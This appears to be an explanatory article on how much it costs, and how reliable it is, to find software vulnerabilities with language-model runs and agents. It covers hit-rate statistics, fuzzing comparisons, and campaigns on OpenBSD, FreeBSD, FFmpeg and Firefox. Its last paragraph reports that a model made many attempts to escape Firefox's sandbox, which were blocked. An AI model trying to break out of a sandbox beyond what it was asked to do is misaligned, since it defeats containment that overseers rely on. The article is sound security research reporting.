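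Suppose 20 runs on the theatre's server each report one real bug. One bug turns up eight times, another four times, two turn up twice each, and four turn up once each, making eight different bugs. Four of the 20 reports concern a bug seen only once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be about a new bug is 4/20, or 20 per cent. If every bug had turned up at least twice, the estimate would be zero, although very rare bugs might still remain.

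The estimate assumes that a bug found only once could easily have been missed. If many of the reported bugs were found only once, there are probably others that were missed by chance.

Good-Turing doesn't estimate how many bugs remain, because a 20 per cent chance of finding a new one could come from one bug with a 20 per cent hit rate or from 200 bugs with hit rates of 0.1 per cent each. A related method called Chao2 gives a rough minimum by squaring the number of bugs that appeared in exactly one run and dividing by twice the number that appeared in exactly two. For the theatre, this gives 16/4, or at least four bugs still to find. *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries* (2026) applies Chao2 to repeated model runs outside security, and also treats the result as a lower bound that depends on how the runs were sampled.

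The best evidence on how such a search slows down comes from fuzzing, the testing of programs with random inputs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same bugs again. By their figures, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find the bugs that one machine finds in five hours and forty minutes. But finding each additional bug in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

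The numbers for hundreds of machines are estimates, made by recording real campaigns and dividing their time stamps. This method assumes that the machines share everything they learn without overhead, so real machines would do worse.

If ten bugs have hit rates of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each doubling of the number of tries yields roughly one more bug, and the tenth bug takes about 500 times as many tries as the first. Böhme and Falk got the same pattern in a simulation with a thousand bugs whose hit rates were spread over many powers of two. They note that the pattern disappears if all the bugs are equally hard to find or if only one is left.

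It can also break down in a real search. In a three-month campaign on one program, libxml2, the fuzzer's progress followed a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines, then rose unexpectedly and followed a second straight line. So a slow period doesn't guarantee that progress will stay slow. Security researcher Cornelius Aschermann, commenting on the result, made a different objection, that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed because a better way to generate inputs can make it orders of magnitude easier to find. A better model could similarly raise the hit rates in a model's search.

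### Do models show the same pattern?

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), the security company Snyk tested how often models repeat their own findings. It scanned ten small JavaScript applications with five configurations of Anthropic's Claude and with its own conventional scanner, running each one five times per application with the same instructions, for a total of 300 scans. The scanner gave the same 44 findings every time, and Snyk used these as the reference set.

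The models' results fell into two very different groups. Counted separately for each configuration, they matched 158 reference findings at least once, and 134 of these (85 per cent) turned up in all five runs. They also reported 161 findings outside the reference set:

| Number of the five runs | Findings outside the reference set |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 23 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 22 |

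With 80 findings seen only once in five rounds, the Good-Turing reasoning suggests that a sixth round would have added about 16 new ones. Many of the reported findings may be false, however, and repeated reports don't show which ones. All 25 model runs on one application reported a database flaw that doesn't exist. The function they flagged only prints its input and returns an empty list. All 25 runs on another application reported a similar flaw that was probably real and that Snyk's scanner had missed.

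The 85 per cent figure is a poor guide to the typical hit rate for real bugs because it leaves out every reference finding that a model missed all five times. The scoring was also generous, since a model got credit for naming the right type of flaw even if it pointed to the wrong line. The applications were tiny, and the reference set came from a product that the researchers' employer sells. The study does show that models find many bugs either consistently or not at all. On the largest application, Claude Opus 4.6 at its high setting gave stable results in five runs and missed every path-traversal flaw (a flaw that lets a stranger reach files outside the permitted folder) each time. Five more identical runs would probably have found very little that was new.

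*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM, 2026) is a closer test of the species pattern. It describes a system that turns old CVEs into search rules. The rules pick out places in a program that resemble past bugs, and a model judges each one. The IBM team ran the system ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged the same 8,115 places each time.

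Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 suspicious places, but the places varied from run to run. The runs reported 243 different places in total, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

| Runs | Different places reported, on average | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | $161 |
| 2 | 166 | $322 |
| 3 | 184 | $483 |
| 5 | 208 | $805 |
| 10 | 243 | $1,610 |

Going from one run to two adds 32 places, and going from five to ten adds 35. Each doubling adds about the same number, which is the pattern Böhme and Falk found for fuzzers. Each new report therefore costs more. The first run costs about $1.20 per place reported, while the tenth adds five or six new places on average, at about $29 each. Wu and colleagues use Chao2 to estimate that this set-up could report about 302 places in all.

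This is only one program, and ten runs are too few to establish a law. Wu and colleagues also did not confirm the reports, so part of the growing list may be false positives that the model reports now and then. In a smaller but more informative check on real bugs, repetition found some that single runs missed. Developers later fixed 21 vulnerabilities in that version of Pillow, and five of these were among the places that the model judged. A typical run reported one of the five, and ten runs together reported four.

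One run with the larger GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and reported 127 places, while five runs with GPT-5 mini cost less and reported about 208. The comparison favours the small model partly because the system had already done the searching and asked the model only narrow questions.

### When the runs share a blind spot

The other 16 vulnerabilities in Pillow never reached the model. The rules did not select 14 of them, and a filter removed the other two. Their hit rate was zero, so more runs would not have found them.

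Fresh runs with the same prompt are independent in the sense that they do not influence one another. But they share the model, the prompt and the selection of code, and any of these can make a bug practically impossible for any of them to find. A searcher who doesn't know whether this has happened cannot rely on the formula. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to give a bug an 8 per cent hit rate or no chance of being found. Then 36 runs have about a 48 per cent chance of finding the bug, compared with the 95 per cent the formula gives for an 8 per cent hit rate. More runs cannot raise that chance above 50 per cent.

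The instructions in a prompt may affect how many vulnerabilities a model reports. Snyk's second study, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested security tools on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities. The built-in review command of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, tells the model to ignore one type of flaw and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. Claude Opus 5 reported 9 of the 20 known vulnerabilities of these three types with that command, and 16 with a general audit prompt. Each set-up ran only once per application, so luck may explain part of the gain, but the gain is consistent with the difference in instructions.

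Combining different tools also helped in that study. Snyk's scanner matched 89 of the 108 vulnerabilities and Claude Code with Opus 5 matched 85, while the two together matched 101. Adding five more AI configurations did not raise the total, which left seven vulnerabilities that every configuration missed. If the misses of all seven configurations had been unrelated, that number would have been less than one on average, so even quite different tools tended to miss the same vulnerabilities.

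Changing only the model may help less. Wu and colleagues gave the same 8,115 places in Pillow to other models. The ten GPT-5 mini runs had already reported 97 to 99 per cent of what the three strongest of these models found. Complete systems that choose which code to read differed more in what they found. On wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, the best single configuration found 33 of 64 vulnerabilities that were later fixed, and five configurations together found 43. Dividing the passes among several models may have helped in *HoF-Bench* for the same reason, since its models received whole files and had to decide for themselves which code looked suspicious.

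A simpler way to get more varied answers is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. For one version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred tries. A higher temperature makes each answer less reliable, but it also makes the answers differ more, which helps over many tries because only one has to be right.

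Varying the prompt takes extra runs when the original prompt was already a good one. In the example of the prompt that may rule a bug out, suppose that one of two prompts has an 8 per cent hit rate and the other never finds the bug. A searcher who doesn't know which prompt works can run each 36 times and have a 95 per cent chance of finding the bug. That is twice as many runs as the right prompt would have needed alone, but it avoids the risk of using only the wrong one.

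A scaffold can also let later runs read notes from earlier ones. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such searches from their method because the hit rate then changes as the search goes on. Good notes can keep a run away from code that others have already covered, but a note that wrongly calls a function safe can cause every later run to miss the bug in it. Carlini and colleagues' scaffold varies the runs without notes by giving each a different starting file. On the theatre's server, some runs would then start with the reminder file, even if the model would always open the booking file first when left to choose.

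## How does search cost grow with the size of the code?

The cost of a search depends on how many pieces the searcher divides the code into, what one run on a piece costs and how many runs each piece gets:

cost = pieces × cost per run × runs per piece

The theatre's server has 200 files. At $10 a run, one run on each file costs $2,000. If a run on the right file finds the bug 8 per cent of the time, a 95 per cent chance of finding it takes 36 runs on that file. But the searcher doesn't know which file has the bug, so every file needs 36 runs, and the search costs $72,000.

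A larger codebase always has more pieces of a given size. Each run may also need more compute, if the model has to read more, and may be less likely to find the bug, if the bug is harder to notice among more code. How fast the total compute grows depends on how the searcher divides the code.

### One file at a time

If each run reads only one file, the cost grows in proportion to the amount of code. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a security company's search of this kind. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, a small and cheap model, reads every file separately, and more calls to the same model check its findings. The model can't run code or decide what to read next, although the pipeline does some text searches. Each file takes about a minute. With 100 files being read at once, 35,000 files would take almost six hours, and 70,000 would take twice as long and cost twice as much.

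A single pass over the code gives a model only one chance to find each bug. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's pipeline with two openly available models on a FreeBSD subsystem of about 50 files that contained a known 17-year-old bug. Both models seemed to have missed it, but a second run cast doubt on that result. The compute for one pass is therefore a minimum, and a thorough search multiplies it by the number of passes.

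### Bugs that involve several files

Reading one file at a time works only if the file contains enough evidence of the bug. The theatre's reminder bug depends on two files, so a run given only one of them has almost no chance of finding it, and repeating the run doesn't help.

Giving each run two files instead of one would take far more runs. Two hundred files make 19,900 pairs, so one pass would cost $199,000 even if a run on a pair cost only $10, the same as a run on a single file. Doubling the number of files would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. A codebase of 35,000 files has 612 million pairs, which would cost about $12 billion at $20 a run.

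Most pairs of files are unrelated, so nobody has to read every pair. If each of the theatre's files is connected to ten others, there are only 1,000 connected pairs, and one pass costs $10,000. If the program grows and each file still has about ten connections, the cost is again proportional to the number of files.

The searcher still has to decide what counts as a connection. A search that pairs functions by their calls would miss the ksmbd logoff bug. Pairing them by the data they share would put both halves of that bug in one pair, but it would also produce many more pairs, because much of a server's code uses the session.

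Reading too little can also produce false reports. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven search tools, including the general coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because one function could return without releasing a block of memory, but it missed that the function's caller released the block. Of Claude Code's 103 false reports, 20 came mainly from this kind of mistake, in which the analysis stopped before it reached the relevant function or file.

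### Searching the likeliest files first

Ranking files reduces the number a search has to cover. Carlini and colleagues' OpenBSD campaign cost about $20 a run. At that price, one run on each of 35,000 files would cost $700,000, while one run on each of the top-ranked 3 per cent (1,050 files) would cost $21,000.

The saving depends on the bug being in the top-ranked 3 per cent of files. If each run reads only its own file, the $21,000 spent on those files cannot find a bug in a lower-ranked one. The searcher has to continue down the list, and reaches a file in the middle only after spending $350,000. Finding nothing in the top 3 per cent also gives almost no evidence about the other 33,950 files.

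Suppose the searcher has $700,000 to find one particular bug, which a run on the right file finds 8 per cent of the time. The money pays for either one run on every file or 33 runs on each file in the top 3 per cent.

| Use of $700,000 | Chance of a hit if the bug is in the top 3% | Chance of a hit if it is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| One run on every file | 8% | 8% |
| 33 runs on each top-ranked file | 94% | 0% |

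Repeating the search on the top-ranked files is more likely to find the bug than searching more files if the bug has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being in one of them. A random ranking would give it a 3 per cent chance, so even a fairly poor ranking can be worth following. If the hit rate were 50 per cent, however, repeating the search would be worthwhile only if the bug had at least an even chance of being in a top-ranked file. Most of the 33 repeats would be wasted when single runs are that reliable, so it would be better to cover more files.

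Ranking the files lowers the cost of the search, but the cost still grows with the size of the program, because a program with twice as many files has twice as many in its top 3 per cent. Searching only the top 1,000 files, whatever the program's size, would keep the search cost constant but cover a smaller share of a larger program. Rating 35,000 files at ten cents each would add $3,500 to the $21,000.

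A file's low rank does less harm when runs that start elsewhere can open other files. On the theatre's server, a run that starts with the booking file can search for other uses of the booking record and open the low-ranked reminder file. In AISLE's pipeline, the model can't move from one file to another like this.

### Larger inputs

The searcher can put more code into each run instead of dividing it into many small pieces. The drawback shows in o3's two results on the Kerberos bug, the known use-after-free that Heelan used to test the model.

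| | Login handler only | All handlers |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per run | 27,000 | 100,000 |
| Hits in 100 runs | 8 | 1 |
| Runs for a 95% chance of a hit | 36 | 299 |
| Input tokens for those runs | about 1 million | about 30 million |

The larger input had 3.7 times as many tokens, and because the hit rate was lower, it took 8.3 times as many runs to reach a 95 per cent chance of finding the bug. In total, that meant reading about 31 times as many tokens.

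The figure of 31 is very uncertain because it depends on a single hit in the second test. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the two hit rates runs from about 1.1 to 350. Multiplying this interval by 3.7 gives a range of about 4 to 1,300 times as many tokens for the larger input. The data support the claim that the larger input was a worse way to find this bug, but not a specific estimate of how much worse.

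The comparison also favours the small input because Heelan knew which handler to choose. Each set of 36 runs uses about 1 million tokens, so searching 30 inputs of that size would use about as many tokens as the 299 runs on all the handlers. Dividing the code therefore uses fewer tokens if fewer than about 30 inputs cover it, assuming that bugs in other handlers are about as easy to find.

Small inputs also separate code that the model may need to see together. o3 found the logoff bug in the runs on all the handlers, whose input included both the code for logging off and the code that lets a second connection join a session. Nobody knows whether o3 would have found the bug with the logoff handler alone.

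### Is large code still a problem for newer models?

Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer models still miss more bugs in larger code. However, the studies compare different bugs, so they can't separate the effect of code size from that of bug difficulty.

Li and colleagues tested their tools on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. The bugs that Codex and Claude Code missed tended to be in longer files than the ones they found. In one Linux file of more than 17,000 lines, a function reserved memory through a project-specific helper and then returned early without releasing the memory. Both agents used text searches to find functions that reserve memory, but neither identified the helper. Li and colleagues think the file's size and complexity were the likely reason.

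Codex missed 44 of the 110 C and C++ bugs. In 40 of those cases, it either failed to recognise an important function or didn't examine the places that called it. The same was true of 40 of the 45 bugs that Claude Code missed. When the researchers gave the agents a list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project, the share of the 50 memory leaks that Codex found rose from 68 to 90 per cent, and Claude Code's share rose from 80 to 96 per cent. So in many of the missed cases, the agent could recognise the flaw but hadn't looked in the right place.

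Longer files may also contain subtler bugs, so the pattern doesn't prove that length causes the misses. But file length made little difference to two of the specialised tools, IRIS and INFERROI, which use conventional program analysis to condense the code before the model judges it. This is some evidence that the amount of text itself matters.

*Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, by Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), reports a similar pattern for whole packages. Their agent, built on GPT-5 mini, searched JavaScript packages for four types of flaw and confirmed 84 per cent of 517 known vulnerabilities, at an average cost of about nine cents a package. Both the cost and the share of failures rose with the number of tokens in the package. However, most of the packages were tiny, with nine out of ten having fewer than about 32,500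 tokens, little more than o3's smaller input.

One failure in Ni and colleagues' tests suggests that the names in a program can matter as much as its size. To check whether the model was relying on memory, they renamed the variables and functions in 143 packages and removed the comments. The number of valid successes barely changed, from 108 to 107. The difference was lodash, a widely used library with about 1,046 JavaScript files. The agent reported eight suspected flaws across several relevant files in the original, but in the altered version it kept listing files and searching for patterns until it reached its limit of 54 steps, and reported nothing.

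So 1,046 files were not too many for the agent when informative names and comments guided it. But the researchers had also hidden the package's name, and lodash is famous enough that the model may have remembered its flaws. A test on one package can't show whether losing the informative names and comments mattered more than losing the package's name.

### Agents that choose what to read

An agent with tools doesn't have to read a whole codebase. It can list the files, search for a word, open one function and follow a call to the next. In the best case, a text search takes it to the right function in a few steps, however large the program is.

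But reading in steps uses extra tokens, because at each step the scaffold normally sends the model the history of the run so far along with whatever it has just read. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the run contains 100,000 tokens of text, but the model processes about 5 million in total (1,000 at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on). Twice as many steps would take about four times as many tokens. Companies can charge less for repeated text, and a scaffold can shorten the history, but the model may then have to reread functions that were removed.

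*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents spend tokens on such searches. It used ten tasks from CyberGym, a collection of real vulnerabilities in open-source C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent gets the source code and must produce an input that crashes the program. Four agents each did every task five times, once without any method meant to reduce costs and once with each of four such methods, for a total of 200 runs.

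The researchers told the agents where outside data enters the program, so the agents knew where to start reading. The researchers didn't describe the bugs or say where they were. A run could last up to two hours.

The 200 runs used 777 million tokens, or about 3.9 million each. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1 per cent of the tokens. Working out what might be wrong and what would trigger it took 17.3 per cent. The rest went on tasks such as writing inputs, testing them and setting up the software.

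The total of about 60 per cent for these two activities is more reliable than the split between them. Lu and colleagues first labelled 55.8 per cent of steps as finding and understanding code and only 4.8 per cent as reasoning about the flaw. After a review, they moved thousands of steps from the first category to the second because the agents had been reading code to test a particular suspicion. The share spent on finding code would probably be higher in an unguided search, where the agent also has to work out where outside data enters.

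Lu and colleagues examined the 67 failed runs and divided the blame for each among the problems they saw. Reasoning about the flaw and its trigger accounted for 40 per cent of the blame. Finding and understanding code accounted for 28 per cent, although it used the most tokens. These percentages are rough because only one researcher made the judgements. They suggest that better navigation would save a lot of money, but that many runs would still fail.

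The choice of scaffold made a large difference to both cost and success. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results without any cost-saving method were:

| Agent | Model | Successes in ten tasks | Cost of all ten | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |
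| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |

The Cybench agent, which shares its name with the collection of puzzles, cost more than eleven times as much per success as OpenCode. This comparison covers only ten tasks with one run each, but the pattern held across the other set-ups. OpenCode succeeded in all 50 of its runs, while Cybench failed in 29 and EnIGMA in 31. Lu and colleagues suggest that Cybench and EnIGMA lost useful information because they cut off old history, though the study doesn't isolate this cause. For both Cybench and EnIGMA, the researchers saw no sign in 17 of the 50 runs that the agent had tested an input.

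These successes include any crash, even one caused by a different bug. OpenCode had only eight successes in which the developers' fix stops the crash, EnIGMA and Codex had five each, and Cybench had three.

CodeGraph, one of the four cost-saving methods, builds a map of the code so that the agent can look up which functions call or refer to each other. It raised OpenCode's cost from $8.58 to $11.19 and EnIGMA's from $21.06 to $58.22, while EnIGMA's successes fell from five to two. Codex's cost fell, but it solved one fewer task. The map sometimes returned only part of a function or code that had little to do with the question, so the agent had to read the source anyway.

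Lu and colleagues then built a tool, AVRI, which saves what the agent has learned about how data reaches a suspicious operation, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again. On 20 new tasks, AVRI reduced Codex's cost by 18 per cent and OpenCode's by 24 per cent without reducing the number of successes. Each set-up again ran only once per task, so luck may explain part of the savings. Both savings are small compared with the elevenfold difference between OpenCode and Cybench.

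### The cost of searching a whole project

Li and colleagues also ran their tools on 24 current open-source projects or parts of projects, from a Linux component of 1,715 lines to Keycloak, a login system of 6 million lines. They had the tools look for only one type of flaw in each project and ran each set-up once.

| Tool | Model | Average cost per project | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | GPT-5.4 | $2.02 | $5.82 |
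| Codex | GPT-5.4 | $5.38 | $16.20 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $9.67 | $45.48 |
| LLMDFA | GPT-5.4 | $58.29 | $110.41 |
| RepoAudit | GPT-5.4 | $85.15 | $566.48 |

The averages are not strictly comparable because only Codex and Claude Code ran on all 24 projects. RepoAudit handles only C and C++, and IRIS and LLMDFA handle only Java.

RepoAudit starts from each place where a certain kind of flaw might begin and has the model trace the functions that call, or are called by, the function containing it. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, one project took 225 million input tokens and cost $1,247.66. On at least one other project, RepoAudit used no tokens, presumably because it found no starting points. Its cost therefore depends on the number of starting points as well as the size of the code.

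Despite the extra expense, RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 found 2 of the 110 known C and C++ bugs, while Codex with the same model found 66. RepoAudit looks for a fixed list of common functions and missed many project-specific ones.

Codex was cheap partly because it read so little of the code. Its cost per project varied by a factor of 13, while project size varied by a factor of about 3,500. The 24 projects total about 25 million lines, or roughly 200 million tokens if they average eight tokens a line, as Heelan's kernel code does. Codex took in about 47 million tokens across all of them, including any text it processed more than once. Unless these projects have far fewer tokens per line, it left at least three quarters of the code unread. Its average cost of $5.38 per project therefore covers a selective reading, and can't be scaled by line count to predict the cost of reading all the code.

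Claude Code cost less than Codex per warning ($1.77 compared with $2.93) but more per real warning (about $8.30 compared with $3.70). The costs per real warning depend on labels that Codex produced for the study. It labelled 35 of its own 44 warnings as real, and 28 of Claude Code's 131. People checked a sample of 621 labels and agreed with 94 per cent of them.

### No direct test with agents

Heelan's two tests come closest to an experiment that changes the amount of code and keeps the bug the same. Heelan gave prompts of different lengths to a model without tools, so the tests don't show how an agent would cope with a larger codebase. None of the 2026 studies tested agents on the same bug in codebases of different sizes. Li et al. and Ni et al. compared different bugs in code of different sizes, while Lu et al. gave different agents the same tasks.

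A direct test would be to have the same agent look for one bug in the module that contains it, then in the surrounding subsystem, and then in the whole program, with a hundred runs at each size. The 300 runs would cost about $1,600 at Codex's average cost per project. The results would show whether the hit rate keeps falling as the code grows, or levels off because the agent can find the right file by text search however large the program is.

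## What have searches of whole codebases cost?

Since August 2025, AI companies, security firms and universities have searched many whole codebases with language models, and some have published what they spent. Anthropic gives a number of runs and a total cost for two searches with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced this model in April 2026 and at first released it only to selected companies and open-source developers.

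### Anthropic's searches with Claude Mythos Preview

Carlini and colleagues used the scaffold described earlier on every program. The model rates the files, and each run focuses on a different one, starting with the highest-rated. A final agent discards minor findings. Each run uses Claude Code in a container with no internet access. The agent can add debugging code or use a debugger, and it decides how many times to test a suspected bug. In almost all of the runs that found bugs, nobody intervened after the first prompt.

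The OpenBSD campaign took about a thousand runs, which cost just under $20 each on average. The 27-year-old bug it found lets a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The bug is hard to see because it combines three small mistakes. The code checks the end of a range of data but not its start, which is normally harmless. It also mishandles a case that looks impossible. That case can occur because the code compares numbers in a way that goes wrong when they are very far apart.

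Searching FFmpeg, a video library, took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. If "several hundred" means between 300 and 700, each run cost between $14 and $33, about the same as for OpenBSD. One of the bugs was 16 years old. FFmpeg marks unused positions in a table with a particular number, and a video frame with an extremely large number of parts can reach the same number. Ordinary videos have only a handful of parts per frame, so they don't cause this clash. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the bug critical. They don't say how many vulnerabilities they found in FFmpeg, but its developers had fixed three of the others by the time of the report, so the average cost per vulnerability was at most about $3,300.

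Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost of searching two other operating systems. On FreeBSD, the model spent several hours on hundreds of files and found a 17-year-old bug, CVE-2026-4747, in its network file-sharing server. They also ran several thousand scans of the Linux kernel and found memory-safety bugs, but don't say how many. At the OpenBSD search's price per run, 3,000 scans would cost about $60,000.

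Anthropic also regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. The model gets one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. The testers grade the worst crash it caused on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program).

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
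|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | "a handful" | 10 |

Mythos Preview therefore caused a low-tier crash in about 8.5 per cent of its runs, and each of the older models in just under 4 per cent. With this many runs, chance can't explain the difference. But the percentages are averages over very different programs, some of which may have had no bug at the entry point tested. Carlini and colleagues don't report the cost of the 7,000 runs or how many of the crashes came from previously unknown bugs.

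### Why one success in 1,000 runs is not a hit rate

The OpenBSD runs focused on different files, so the result can't be read as a hit rate of 0.1 per cent, which would require repeated runs on the same code.

Suppose the theatre pays for one run on each of its 200 files, and only the run that starts with the booking file finds the reminder bug. The model has then had one success in one try on that file, which is compatible with any hit rate from 2.5 to 100 per cent. The other 199 runs started with other files, so they don't count as failed attempts on the booking file.

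Anyone who wants to repeat the search needs to know which interpretation is right. If each OpenBSD run had a 0.1 per cent chance of finding the bug, a second campaign of a thousand runs would find it 63 per cent of the time. If only the run that started with the right file could find it, a second campaign would succeed as often as that one run does, which could be 5 per cent of the time or 90 per cent. The campaign might also need fewer runs in that case. If the right file were among the hundred rated highest, the first hundred runs would be as likely to find the bug as all thousand.

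Anthropic has published none of the figures needed to calculate the hit rate: how many of the thousand runs started with the file that contains the bug, how many others opened that file, and how many reported the bug.

As with o3's logoff bug, the calculation would also need to account for equally subtle bugs that the campaign missed. Carlini and colleagues describe this bug because it was the most critical one they found.

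The campaign's yield is a safer figure for planning. If the several dozen findings numbered 40, the model produced one every 25 runs. That average mixes easy and hard bugs, and the yield should fall as the search moves down the list to less promising files.

### A cheap model on every file

In the same month, AISLE used its scanner, nano-analyzer, to have OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano briefly check nearly every file in the FreeBSD kernel, rather than pay for long runs by a strong model on selected files. The scan covered about 35,000 files, with 7.5 million lines, in ten hours.

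For each file, the model first writes a short briefing on what the code does, where outside data enters and which buffers have a fixed size. In a second call, the model uses the briefing to look for common kinds of memory-safety bug.

Hundreds of findings remained after later calls checked them. AISLE sorted these by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Several were real. Two were in the same part of FreeBSD as the 17-year-old bug that Anthropic had found. AISLE lists both as confirmed, but it describes a maintainer's confirmation of only the first, where FreeBSD had never adopted a correction from 2017. Another was a memory-corruption bug in the networking code that was about 26 years old. FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity when AISLE published. AISLE also scanned the OpenBSD kernel and reported several possible bugs there, but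 gave no details.

AISLE ran six models on three files with known bugs to estimate how often the pipeline finds a bug when it reaches the right file. It also ran them on a corrected version of the first file, where the right answer is that the bug is gone.

| Model | 17-year-old FreeBSD bug | 26-year-old FreeBSD bug | OpenSSL bug | False alarms on corrected file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
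| Qwen3-32B | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gpt-5.4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the models. Finding a bug in two of three runs is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent, and finding it in all three is compatible with any rate above 29 per cent. The table does show that small models can find these bugs in whole files, one of which has 1,653 lines. If gpt-5.4-nano's true hit rate on the first bug is two in three, a second pass over the kernel would raise the chance of finding that bug from 67 to 89 per cent.

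These rates would be far too optimistic for most other bugs. gpt-5.4-nano had already found the 26-year-old bug, so AISLE knew the model could find it. AISLE chose the OpenSSL bug from 15 that it had discovered earlier with other methods, because the models found this one most reliably. The models found only a handful of the 15 reliably and some not at all. AISLE also expects nano-analyzer to miss many of the more complex logic bugs AISLE has found, in which the code doesn't misuse memory but does something its designers didn't intend.

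### Does the $100 total add up?

AISLE says it spent under $100 on model use for the two kernel scans and all the tests combined. It doesn't publish token counts, but it lists the price of gpt-5.4-nano as $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens.

At eight tokens a line, FreeBSD's 7.5 million lines come to about 60 million tokens. The first two calls for each file both include the whole file, so together they use 120 million input tokens, which cost $24. We assume each of these calls also includes 1,000 tokens of instructions and produces 500 tokens of output.

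| Part of the first two calls | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, read twice | 120 million | $24 |
| Instructions | 70 million | $14 |
| Output | 35 million | $44 |
| Total | 225 million | $82 |

The remaining $18 would have to pay for checking the findings, scanning OpenBSD and running the tests. That's possible if the answers were shorter than this estimate assumes, but a total of $200 or $300 is just as plausible. Even $300 for FreeBSD alone would be less than a cent per file, so the claim that such a scan is very cheap still holds. The total also seems to leave out the coding assistants that AISLE used to review the best findings.

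The same calculation helps explain why Anthropic's searches cost so much more. AISLE guessed that Mythos Preview would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the first two calls on every FreeBSD file would cost about $9,000 rather than $82, and one agent run per file would cost the $700,000 calculated earlier. The model's higher price therefore multiplies the cost by about 110, and the much longer runs multiply it by nearly 80 again. An agent uses the extra tokens to read other files and run the program.

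### Firefox: many bugs, but no bill

Mozilla has published more than almost anyone else about what its Firefox search found, but it has not published the number of runs or the cost. The work began in early 2026, when Anthropic's researchers found 22 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* reports that this first scan covered nearly 6,000 C++ files.

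Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla then built its own scaffold on top of its fuzzing system. In each job, the model searches one file on a temporary virtual machine and can write and run tests. Staff choose the files with help from automated signals. Mozilla essentially tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug, and asks it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. This prompt is less neutral than Anthropic's, because Mozilla can't know whether any given file has a bug.

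Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It usually bases a high rating on the kind of crash, because it generally doesn't test whether an attack would work. Across all its releases that month, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271 in Firefox 150, outsiders reported 41, and the remaining 111 came in roughly equal parts from Mythos Preview (for other releases), from other models in the same scaffold, and from older methods such as fuzzing. Models running in the scaffold therefore found about 345 of the 423.

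Mozilla credits both its improved scaffold and the models for the rise from 22 bugs with Opus 4.6 to 271 with Mythos Preview. The two searches may also have used very different numbers of runs, so the rise doesn't measure how much better the newer model is. Digital Citizen says all 271 bugs came from a single pass. In its announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), Mozilla calls the work an "initial evaluation" and doesn't say how many runs each file got.

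In the logs of failed runs, Mozilla also found many attempts by the model to escape Firefox's sandbox with a method that outside researchers had used in the past. These attempts failed because Mozilla had since changed Firefox's design to block that method.

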